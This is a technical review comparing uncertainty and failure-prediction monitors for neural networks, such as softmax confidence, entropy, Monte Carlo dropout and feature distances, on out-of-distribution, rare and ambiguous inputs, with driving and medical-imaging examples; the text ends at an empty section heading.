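# Comparing uncertainty and failure-prediction methods for neural networks on out-of-distribution and underrepresented inputs

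## Background: why neural networks need failure monitors

A failure monitor, or supervisor, runs alongside a neural network and estimates, for each input, whether the network's answer is probably wrong. A deep neural network passes an input through many layers of arithmetic, using numerical weights that training has adjusted to fit a set of examples. It returns an answer for any input of the right format, even one unlike any of those examples. Engineers add monitors where a wrong answer can do harm, such as in self-driving cars and software that analyzes medical scans.

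Neural networks need failure monitors even if they are tested before release. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a network learns from examples, so engineers have no written specification to check it against. There are also far too many possible images to test, and a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

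Suppose a car has a front camera and two networks trained on the same footage. One recognises traffic signs and the other sets the steering angle. Most frames show sunny weather, a few show rain, and none show snow.

### How a network arrives at an answer

The sign network is a classifier. Its last layer computes one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With scores f_1 to f_K for K classes, the probability of class k is

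p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)).

If a classifier gives "stop", "give way" and "speed limit" scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest value, 0.67, is the softmax confidence, the usual baseline for predicting failures.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same three probabilities, although they might reflect much weaker evidence for every class. The probabilities must also add up to one, so the network divides the full probability among the traffic signs even when the photograph shows a tree. Widening the gaps between scores raises the confidence, so scores of 10, 5 and 0 keep the same ranking but give "stop" a probability of 0.99.

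The steering network performs regression, so it outputs a quantity, such as four degrees to the left, with no indication of how much to trust it. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, call ordinary networks of this sort point-prediction networks. Errors are also harder to define here than for a classifier. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that the correct steering angle for a bend depends on the car's speed, and that nobody can say in advance how many degrees of deviation make an error. They therefore count a failure when the car crashes or leaves the road.

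### What happens far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to distrust softmax confidence on strange inputs. ReLU units, a very common type, output zero for negative sums and pass positive ones through unchanged. A network built from them divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays inside one region. From then on, the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to the factor, so softmax confidence approaches 1.

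This theorem has limited force for real images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a maximum and a photograph can't be scaled indefinitely. They also tested a network on real photographs, after training it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its confidence averaged 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and still averaged 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, for which every answer it could give was wrong. A randomly chosen house-number photograph received lower confidence than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test image about 85% of the time.

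Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) set out to explain that pattern in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. Across image datasets and network designs, softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC (the probability just described, where 50% is guessing) of 75% to 99%. They traced most of the shortfall to overlapping features rather than runaway extrapolation. A network's last layers keep the features that tell the training classes apart and discard the rest, so an unfamiliar image can end up with the same features as a familiar one, and no score computed from those features can separate the two. In networks trained from scratch, they attributed 7.4 points of lost AUROC to this overlap and 4.2 to softmax itself. Networks first trained on a large general image collection avoided nearly all of both losses, at least on the five datasets in that test. All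 of these experiments used unrelated image collections as the unfamiliar data, which are easier to detect than snow on a known road.

A regression network's errors can be harder to notice than a classifier's. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight datasets that outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class, so its confidence is usually low, which gives some warning. For a network trained to minimise squared error, it is the average target. If the steering network behaved this way in snow, it would output something near the average angle in its training data, probably close to straight ahead, and that angle would look ordinary. The regression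 networks that Kang and colleagues tested also predicted a spread around each output, and on simple image tests that spread widened as the inputs became less like the training data. A network that outputs only a steering angle gives no such estimate. The drift towards a constant has known exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to cause errors.

Not all neural networks are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared the calibration of older and newer image classifiers. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the images became more corrupted. Newer ones such as ConvNeXt were underconfident on familiar images, and their calibration improved under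 corruption because the usual shift towards overconfidence offset part of that underconfidence. Adjusting the confidences after training improved calibration on familiar data, but under the harshest corruptions it left one of the newer networks, EVA, worse calibrated than it was without the adjustment. The pattern may not hold in other fields. On four sets of medical images, the design of the network mattered more than its generation.

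A monitor has to predict failures, which means ranking a network's answers so that wrong ones receive higher uncertainty than right ones. This is a little different from calibration, since lowering every confidence by ten points spoils the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. The results of Hekler and colleagues therefore do not show whether newer networks are easier to monitor.

### Where the monitor sits

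In the architecture that Weiss and Tonella describe, the network makes a prediction from a camera frame, and a monitor assigns the same frame an uncertainty score. The monitor then compares the score with a threshold fixed beforehand. If the score is below the threshold, the prediction passes to the rest of the system; if it is above, the system discards the prediction and starts a fallback. The score can be any single number, not necessarily a probability, that rises with the likelihood of an error or, in regression, with its severity.

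The right fallback depends on how much time there is. A car might switch on its warning lights and slow to a stop, and a diagnostic program can pass the scan to a doctor. A website can ask its user for more information. Hein and colleagues also mention redundant sensors, which would let a car keep driving using other evidence.

Setting the threshold to miss fewer failures causes more false alarms. Stocco and Calzana observe that in a car, a missed failure can mean a fatal crash, while a false alarm causes discomfort. Frequent false alarms are still a problem. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. The network made an error on about 20% of the images. Three monitors working together caught just under half of those errors, but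 they also raised false alarms on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues concluded that such a system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Monitors differ in the kind of uncertainty they detect, which is usually divided into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data or a poor model, and better training could in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input, and more training cannot remove it.

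Weiss and Tonella illustrate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with handwritten digits. One image shows a stroke that could be a 1 or a 4. The uncertainty is aleatoric because no person or model, however good, can tell which digit the writer intended. Another image shows the number four as a Roman numeral. The correct label is clearly 4, but a network trained only on Arabic digits has no basis for predicting that label, so the uncertainty is epistemic. A slightly disturbed background can also cause epistemic uncertainty if all the training images had clean backgrounds.

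In the car, snow creates epistemic uncertainty, which training on snowy footage would reduce. A fork in the road creates aleatoric uncertainty if the steering network receives only the camera image, because left and right are both correct. A network trained on such frames with squared error would average the two directions and steer between them.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that it is a modelling convention, and that the same variability may count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. If the steering network receives the planned route as well as the image, the fork is no longer ambiguous, and any remaining uncertainty there comes from training.

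### Absent, rare and ambiguous inputs

Snow, rain and the fork stand for three kinds of difficult input, and a monitor that copes with one may miss another.

An image of a snowy stop sign is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. This is a covariate shift, because snow changes how the sign looks but not what it means. Other OOD inputs don't belong to any of the network's classes. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the network has no class for dogs.

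Rain is underrepresented, meaning that it appears in the training data, but rarely. Failures on such inputs are easy to overlook because they barely change average accuracy. If 1% of the frames are rainy and the sign network misreads half of those, its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, define a truly ambiguous input to a classifier as one for which more than one class has a probability above zero, P(c | x) > 0. This is the true probability for the task, not a network's estimate of it. Strictly, the definition includes inputs with even a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to a second class, so in practice ambiguity is a matter of degree. A network's low confidence is poor evidence of ambiguity. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 images from a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten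 digits on which a classifier's probabilities were most spread out, and by eye judged only 18 of them potentially ambiguous.

Their medical example, a program that looks for cancer in ultrasound images, shows why the cause matters. If a scan contains a kind of implant that the training data hardly covered, a human expert should label it, and the labelled scan can then be used to improve the network. If the scan doesn't hold enough information to decide, the program should output a probability, which the patient can use in choosing further tests. If the image isn't an ultrasound scan, the program should refuse to classify it and raise an alert. When Weiss and colleagues compared 16 supervisors, those best at detecting ambiguity did worse on the other types of difficult input, and vice versa.

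Terms vary between authors, which makes results hard to compare. Weiss and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for anything insufficiently represented in training, so they count the implant as OOD and would count rain as well. Separating underrepresented inputs from OOD ones is still useful, because a few rainy frames may be enough for a monitor to classify rain as familiar but too few for the network to learn to drive in it. None of the three categories coincides with error, since a network can steer well through snow and fail in sunshine. Some researchers prefer to target the inputs a given network gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope.

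### Internal methods and external monitors

An internal method computes its score from the outputs or hidden values of the monitored network, or of retrained copies of it. Softmax confidence is the simplest case. Other internal methods run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, or compare several networks trained on the same data. An external monitor is a separate model that scores the input alone. It might learn to reconstruct the training images and flag any frame that it reconstructs badly. Ferreira and colleagues count a separately built monitor as external even when it reads the network's hidden layers. This report counts such a monitor as internal, because the comparison depends on the information that a monitor uses.

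The arguments for external monitors are largely about engineering. A separate team can build one without access to the network's code, and it keeps working when the developers replace the network. Stocco and Calzana chose an external monitor for their driving system partly for these reasons. They note that a network trained only on motorways will still produce steering angles in a narrow city street, and a monitor can raise an alarm by comparing the street with the training images, without using the network.

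Ferreira and colleagues call an external monitor's independence from the network a double-edged sword. Two networks trained on the same footage can learn different features, and one may handle rain while the other drifts out of its lane. An external monitor gives a rainy frame the same score in both cars, because its calculation doesn't use anything from the network. An internal method can respond to the difference, but where the network maps a strange input onto familiar features, a score based on those features will look normal.

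The runway experiment gives some idea of the size of these effects. An external monitor checked simple image properties such as brightness and saturation, while an internal one compared the network's last-layer values with those recorded during correct detections. On ordinary test images, both caught errors amounting to about 4% of all images, but the external monitor wrongly rejected 15% of the images and the internal one 6.6%. In dense artificial fog, the network failed on 29% of images. The external monitor caught nearly all of these failures and the internal one about a quarter, but the external monitor did so by rejecting about 95% of the foggy images, with false alarms making up 67% of all foggy images. Under the heaviest noise, it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues consider that acceptable for rare conditions, and it may well be for a landing aircraft with a pilot on board.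 However, the experiment tested two deliberately simple monitors on one task, and the corruptions altered exactly the properties that the external monitor measured.

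## Deciding what the monitor must detect and on which inputs

Any comparison of monitors needs a definition of success, and researchers use two. A monitor succeeds at OOD detection by rejecting inputs unlike the training data, and at failure prediction by rejecting wrong answers, whatever the input looks like. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set up both as standard tasks. They used softmax confidence as the baseline for each, because errors and OOD inputs both tended to receive lower confidence than correct predictions. Many later researchers measured only OOD detection, often assuming that a monitor good at one task would be good at the other.

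### Where the two goals conflict

The sign network can be right or wrong on a familiar sunny frame, and right or wrong on an unfamiliar snowy one. A monitor should act as follows in each case:

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Both goals: accept | OOD detection: accept. Failure prediction: reject |
| **Unfamiliar input** | OOD detection: reject. Failure prediction: accept | Both goals: reject |

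Suppose the car records 900 sunny frames and 100 snowy ones, and the network misreads 45 of the sunny frames and 40 of the snowy ones. A perfect OOD detector rejects all 100 snowy frames, so it catches the 40 errors in snow but misses the 45 in sun, and it discards 60 correct readings. A perfect failure predictor rejects only the 85 misread frames.

Detecting OOD inputs differs from detecting errors because networks get some familiar inputs wrong and some unfamiliar ones right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step marks the point where the photographs become OOD, and a detector that rejected every photograph at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every error it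 caught. These results count against the premise that "a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set", on which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still bases OOD detection.

### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should drop OOD detection as the test of a monitor and count errors instead. Their definition starts from the scope of a network f, the set of inputs on which its answer f(x) matches the correct answer Ω(x):

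D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope, and the ideal monitor rejects exactly those inputs. Retraining the network changes D_f and therefore the ideal monitor, but not the ideal OOD detector, which depends only on the training data. The out-of-model-scope target is also easier to apply in practice, since anyone with labelled test images can run the network and see which answers are wrong, whereas the boundary of the training distribution is a matter of judgement.

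To find out how much the choice matters, they took existing networks of two designs trained on each of three image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each collection with nine OOD sets: three with unseen classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three with adversarial images. This gave 54 combinations of network and OOD set.

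They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each image, and measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejected. Median recall was below 93% even with unseen classes, the most favorable case for the detector. With altered and adversarial images, recall was lower and the detector also rejected many correct answers. Recall with unseen classes depends heavily on the mix of test images. If a network errs on 5% of familiar inputs and on every input from an unseen class, a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors when half of all inputs come from unseen classes, but only 17% when one in a hundred does. Most deployed systems are probably closer to the second case.

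The second experiment compared six real monitors. Four used the network's class scores: softmax confidence, the related energy score, and a version of each with ReAct, which clips unusually large values in the last hidden layer. The other two used hidden features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, while Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the training features and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. For each goal, Guérin and colleagues tested whether each pair of monitors differed consistently across the 54 combinations.

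The monitors ranked differently at catching errors than at catching OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on OOD inputs, and the benefit of ReAct was also clearer for errors. Thresholds may explain part of the difference, since five of the monitors used the threshold that best balanced recall and precision in hindsight, while Outside-the-Box has a fixed rule. Still, a reader who saw only the OOD results would have a different view of which monitor was safest.

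A monitor meant to recognise familiar inputs should learn from all the training images, but one meant to recognise inputs the network handles correctly should leave out the training images that the network still gets wrong. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Excluding such images when drawing the boxes raised the average recall of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

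### How better OOD detection can mean worse failure prediction

A method can improve at OOD detection by getting worse at recognising errors. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain this by sorting inputs into three groups: familiar inputs the network gets right, familiar inputs it gets wrong, and OOD inputs. An OOD detector has to group the familiar errors with the familiar inputs the network gets right, while a failure predictor has to group them with the OOD inputs.

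Their example is the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores, so it reflects their overall size as well as the gaps between them. It equals 2.4 for the scores 2, 1 and 0, and −7.6 for −8, −9 and −10, although softmax gives both sets the same probabilities. That helps with inputs that provide little evidence for any class. But the energy score can also make an undecided prediction look slightly safer than a confident one. For example, a familiar image with scores of 10, 0 and 0 has a softmax confidence of nearly 1 and an energy score of 10.0. Another familiar image with scores of 10, 10 and 0 is split evenly between two classes, so its softmax confidence is only 0.5, but its energy score is 10.7.

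Xia and Bouganis found this pattern in a network trained on 200 classes of everyday photographs, with plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist as the OOD inputs. The energy score beat softmax confidence at OOD detection but was no better at separating OOD inputs from correct predictions. Its whole advantage came from scoring errors on familiar inputs more like correct predictions, which made it the worse monitor overall.

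*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) notes that standard OOD detectors tend to reject in-distribution inputs that the network misclassifies. These rejections count as correct in a failure-prediction test but as false alarms in an OOD test.

### Medical images with rulers and annotations

Unseen classes make the conflict look smaller than it is, because the network is wrong on all of them. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) used unfamiliar images that the network could still diagnose correctly. They sorted two public image collections by hand according to whether each image contained an artefact with no bearing on the disease. The artefact was a ruler in the skin photographs and an annotation in the breast ultrasound scans.

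Anthony and Kamnitsas trained ResNet18 and VGG16 networks on 90% of the artefact-free images and kept 10% for testing. The skin networks were trained to distinguish ordinary moles from other lesions, and the breast networks to classify scans as normal, benign or malignant. The OOD inputs were the 478 images with artefacts, 250 of skin and 228 of breast tissue. Anthony and Kamnitsas also made a counterfactual of each OOD image, a copy without the artefact, by covering the artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothing the edges. They chose this over an image generator to avoid introducing a new artefact.

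They then ran 16 internal methods on networks trained from five random starting points, and scored each method twice: on telling images with artefacts from images without, and on telling wrong diagnoses from right ones. These are the average AUROC values for four of the methods with ResNet18, in percent:

| Method | Skin: artefacts | Skin: errors | Breast: artefacts | Breast: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
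| Softmax confidence | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| MC dropout | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 49.9 | 64.2 | 56.0 | 66.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |

On the skin images, softmax confidence, dropout and ensembles were no better than chance at detecting rulers. The Mahalanobis distance led by 27 points on that task and was about two points behind at detecting errors, a gap too small to be strong evidence. The breast scans give much stronger evidence of a conflict between detecting artefacts and detecting errors. The Mahalanobis distance was again the best at detecting artefacts there, but its score for errors was barely above chance and almost 14 points below that of softmax confidence. With VGG16, that gap was 10 points. Only about 55 artefact-free breast scans were left for testing, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but their direction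 was the same for both networks and both diseases.

A few methods did reasonably well at both tasks. On the skin images, DICE, which adjusts how the network computes its output, scored 68.5 at detecting rulers and 67.8 at detecting errors. But Anthony and Kamnitsas had tuned its settings on OOD images, and they present its scores as an upper bound.

The counterfactuals help explain why softmax confidence missed the rulers. Removing the artefact sometimes lowered the network's confidence, so the artefact had been raising it. A ruler can resemble an intensity pattern that happened to go with one diagnosis in the training data. The feature methods scored lower on predicting errors because an image can look unusual without being hard to diagnose. Anthony and Kamnitsas applied the Mahalanobis distance to an early layer, where artefacts are easiest to detect, but they report that it was also comparatively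 poor at predicting errors at other layers.

In their last experiment, Anthony and Kamnitsas put a threshold on each score and examined the accepted diagnoses. Softmax confidence made these diagnoses more accurate but rejected images with artefacts hardly more often than other images. The Mahalanobis distance rejected many more images with artefacts, but the accepted diagnoses could be less accurate than with no monitor. They recommend using both kinds of monitor.

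The experiment also showed a weakness in counting errors. Some diagnoses were right only while the artefact was present and became wrong once it was removed. Among the images with artefacts that softmax confidence accepted, the share of these diagnoses was higher than before, yet an error count treats each one as a success for the monitor. If another hospital places its rulers differently, the same network could start making mistakes with high confidence, and the original score would not have reflected that risk. The counterfactuals identify such cases only approximately, because retouching an image may itself occasionally change a diagnosis, but they still provide information that the correct label alone cannot.

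### Whether OOD detectors detect OOD inputs

The argument so far has been that OOD detection is the wrong goal for a monitor. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most internal methods are unsuited even to OOD detection. Feature distances measure whether an input produces unusual features in the network, and softmax confidence measures whether the network gives one of its labels a much higher probability than the others. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

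A network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then tested on dogs. Its training did not require it to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. Softmax confidence can also fail because familiar inputs can be ambiguous. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many pictures show objects from several classes. Networks rightly assign these pictures high uncertainty, and uncertainty scores separated them from pictures of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

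One remedy Li and colleagues consider is training larger networks on more data, which learn richer features, but slowly. To estimate the best performance any feature-based method could reach, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, although a real monitor would not have those OOD images for training. Even with one of the largest vision networks available to them, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of unseen classes. A more flexible classifier might do better, so this result only estimates the limit.

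Their objection to ensembles and other measures of epistemic uncertainty is more theoretical. Such uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulates. With unlimited pictures of cats and trucks, it would in principle disappear, even though dogs would still be OOD. In a small demonstration, a method of this kind became worse at OOD detection as the training set grew, but the demonstration covered only the last layer of a network. A full network has far more parameters, and separately trained copies might still make different predictions for dogs no matter how many pictures of cats they were trained on.

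The same criticism applies to external monitors that estimate how probable an input is under the training data. Suppose inputs are numbers, with familiar ones centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same probability, so a monitor using it would score them as equally unusual. Yet 2 is about seven times as likely to occur among the unfamiliar numbers as among the familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. The best detector therefore needs information about the unfamiliar data, which the monitor's builder usually lacks.

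The ambiguous photographs are a problem for OOD detection, but a failure predictor should give them high uncertainty, because the network is more likely to be wrong about them. The dogs are a problem for both. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate directly whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, and they want engineers to decide first whether they need detection at all. For noisy images, or scans from another hospital, a network that copes with the change is often more useful than one that flags it. Coping with changes and detecting them can also conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a broad set of outliers, its accuracy on altered but still recognisable images fell by more than 10%.

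### Inputs with no correct answer

OOD detection is easier to justify when the network cannot give a right answer. If the network has no class for dogs, every answer it gives about a dog is wrong, so the monitor should reject the image whatever the output. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) scores monitors separately on detecting OOD inputs and on avoiding errors, but always counts rejecting an unseen class as correct. The paper also describes images too damaged to interpret, such as a black frame from a failed camera. If that frame is still labelled "stop sign", a network that outputs "stop sign" has matched the label only by guessing.

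Guérin and colleagues would not object, since an input from an unseen class is out-of-model-scope by their definition. The remaining disagreement is over how heavily to penalize each mistake. Xia and Bouganis assign a penalty of β to each accepted error on a familiar input, 1 − β to each accepted input from an unseen class, and nothing to a correct answer. The two mistakes are equally bad when β is 0.5, but when β is 0.2, accepting a dog is four times as bad as misreading a familiar sign. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) also counts every accepted OOD input as a failure. This is reasonable for unseen classes, but in a test with snowy road signs it would mark a correctly read stop sign as an error.

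Engineers may want a monitor to reject some inputs even if the network would have been right. Dario and colleagues distinguish the training distribution from the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which engineers intend a system to work. For their runway detector, these conditions include limits on the aircraft's position and angle. Outside those limits, the network shouldn't receive the image at all, however accurate it would be. A monitor can enforce such limits by checking the aircraft's instruments, without measuring uncertainty. The training distribution and the operational design domain can differ. Only about 64% of the images supplied for training fell within the intended conditions, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest.

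For most systems, failure prediction is the better main goal, as long as any answer to an unseen class or a meaningless image counts as wrong. A separate rule can enforce operating limits.

### Choosing the test inputs

Engineers can start by listing the kinds of difficult input they expect and noting for each whether a correct answer exists and what the system should do. They then run the network on every test input and record whether it was right, which lets them score both goals on the same images. Each kind of input needs its own score, because a pooled score depends on the proportion of each kind in the test set. At least one kind should not be used to tune the monitors.

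Several kinds of test input are necessary because success on one is weak evidence of success on another. *SCOD* (2024) proves that no method can learn to reliably reject both errors on familiar inputs and OOD inputs from familiar data alone, unless it makes assumptions about the data. In practice, Li, Lu and colleagues found that the features that best revealed one set of OOD images made detection worse on others.

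**Corruptions** are altered copies of ordinary images, with blur, noise or artificial fog. They are easy to make, and the original labels usually still apply. Because their strength can be varied, they can be used to test whether a monitor's score rises as the network's accuracy falls. They can't establish how well the monitor will work in real weather, or even on a different corruption. Ferreira and colleagues tested an external monitor that reconstructs images of traffic signs, using a scale on which 1 is perfect detection, 0 is guessing and −1 is always wrong. It scored 0.81 in heavy artificial snow and −0.28 in heavy artificial fog. At the highest strengths, someone also has to check that the images are still recognisable.

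**Unseen classes** provide a clean test of whether a monitor catches inputs the network can't classify correctly, because the monitor should reject all of them. But a test set made up only of unseen classes contains no correct predictions, so it can't show whether the monitor accepts those. The difficulty depends on how similar the new classes are to the old. For a network trained on German road signs, Ferreira and colleagues used Belgian signs as a close set and CIFAR-10 photographs as a distant one. A comparison should include both kinds, and evaluators should first check that none of the new classes appears in the training data under another name.

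**New artefacts**, such as the rulers, test a small change that leaves the correct answer intact. With counterfactual copies, they can also reveal answers that are right by luck. Results for one artefact may not carry over to another, even one of the same shape. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 methods on artefacts of different colours. Most were better at detecting ink marks and colour charts that resembled the reddish skin lesions than the same objects in black or green. The average loss in AUROC for dissimilar colours was 7.1 points for feature methods and 1.5 for methods based on the network's output. Recolouring the charts digitally produced the same pattern, so differences between the photographs alone did not cause it. The ink colour that most reduced accuracy was not reliably the easiest to detect. Across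 colours, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC was only 0.39. An artefact test should therefore vary the colour and report errors as well as detections.

**Ambiguous inputs** test whether a monitor responds to aleatoric uncertainty. They are useful for testing systems that can ask a person or wait for a better image. If a digit could equally be a 1 or a 4 and the test set labels it a 4, the network's answer is right or wrong by chance, and no monitor can predict which. It is therefore better to score whether the monitor flags the ambiguity, using images that several people have labelled. A good score does not show that the monitor can handle unfamiliar inputs, on which a network may be confident and wrong.

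**Rare classes and groups** belong to the training distribution, so a perfect OOD detector would accept them all. Only a failure-prediction test can show whether a monitor catches the model's errors on them, and it is hard to get enough examples for one. In Anthony and Kamnitsas's test, only seven of the 228 annotated breast scans were from the normal class, too few to support any conclusion about that class. A test of rare cases needs extra examples collected on purpose and a record of which group each belongs to, and it covers only the recorded groups.

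In tests of **faulty models on ordinary inputs**, engineers change the network but keep the images the same. They can train one version properly and another on too few images or wrong labels, then run both on the same ordinary test set. All the additional errors fall on familiar inputs, so an OOD test would miss them. Only an internal method can respond to these errors, because an external monitor's scores don't change when the network does. The test can't show how either monitor would behave in snow, and a deliberately damaged network may fail in cruder ways than one that has passed its release tests.

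## Setting up internal methods: softmax, dropout, ensembles and feature distances

An engineer can start monitoring the sign network with the probabilities it already produces. The other internal methods need repeated runs, extra networks or stored features from the training images. Each method relies on an assumption about what happens inside a network on unfamiliar inputs, and fails where that assumption is wrong.

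### Softmax confidence and entropy

Softmax confidence needs one ordinary run of the network. Subtracting the confidence from one gives an uncertainty score:

u(x) = 1 − max_k p_k.

Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k.

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K classes are equally likely. For the earlier example of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, entropy is 1.20 bits, and the maximum is 1.58. Weiss and Tonella also tested the gap between the two largest probabilities.

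All these scores rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose one frame receives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175. The first frame is more uncertain by softmax confidence, but the second is more uncertain by entropy, at 1.28 bits against 0.97. If the probabilities were accurate, softmax confidence would be the better failure predictor, because one minus the top probability would be the exact chance of an error. The probabilities are rarely accurate, so it makes sense to test both scores. Neither score has any settings, although the length of training affects the probabilities.

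Uncertainty should rise on a strange sign because the sign may share features with several known ones, which brings their scores closer together. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards high probability for the right class of each training image and doesn't constrain the probabilities on other inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier becomes more confident as almost any input moves far enough from the data. They also proposed a training procedure that penalises high confidence far from the training data, which lowered confidence there and left the test error about the same. This procedure produces a different network, so a comparison should list it as a separate entry and not as an improved way of reading the old one.

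### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the software switches off a random share of the hidden units, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
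2. At run time, pass the input through the network T times, switching off a new random set of units each time.
3. Average the T sets of probabilities and predict the class with the highest average.
4. Compute the uncertainty from that average, or from the variation among the runs.

The averaged probability of class k is p̄_k = (1/T) Σ_t p_tk, where p_tk is the probability of class k in run t. The steering network's prediction is the mean of the T angles, and its uncertainty is their variance.

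Averaging probabilities over several runs can correct some of the overconfidence of a single run. If a sign network has two classes whose scores differ by 5 in an ordinary run, its confidence is 0.99. Three dropout runs might produce differences of 11, 5 and −1. The mean difference is still 5, but the probabilities are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.27, which average 0.75.

Intuitively, predictions should vary more on unfamiliar inputs because training fits all the thinned-out networks to the same examples. They should give similar predictions on those examples, but nothing makes them do so elsewhere. Gal and Ghahramani also gave a mathematical reason by showing that training with dropout approximates a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts from known data points and typically becomes less certain further away from them.

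They demonstrated the effect by running a digit classifier 100 times on each of 12 images of a handwritten 1, gradually rotated from one image to the next. As the digit rotated, the predicted class changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. Around these changes, the class scores from different runs overlapped, so different runs predicted different digits, even where a single run could have high confidence. This illustration used only one digit and did not measure how well the method predicts errors.

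**Number of runs.** Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Weiss and Tonella found that going beyond about 20 runs hardly changed the accuracy of the accepted predictions. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the runs can be done in parallel without adding delay, but Weiss and Tonella note that a small onboard computer may not have the capacity for that.

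**Dropout rate.** Gal and Ghahramani used rates from 0.005 in very small networks to 0.5 in the digit classifier. Weiss and Tonella trained ten networks at each rate from 0.1 to 0.9 on three image tasks. Rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well, and very high rates made failure prediction worse. A higher rate creates more variation, but this helps a monitor only if the variation is greater on wrong answers than on right ones. The rate also controls how strongly dropout regularizes the network during training, so changing it can change the predictions.

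### When dropout variance stays flat

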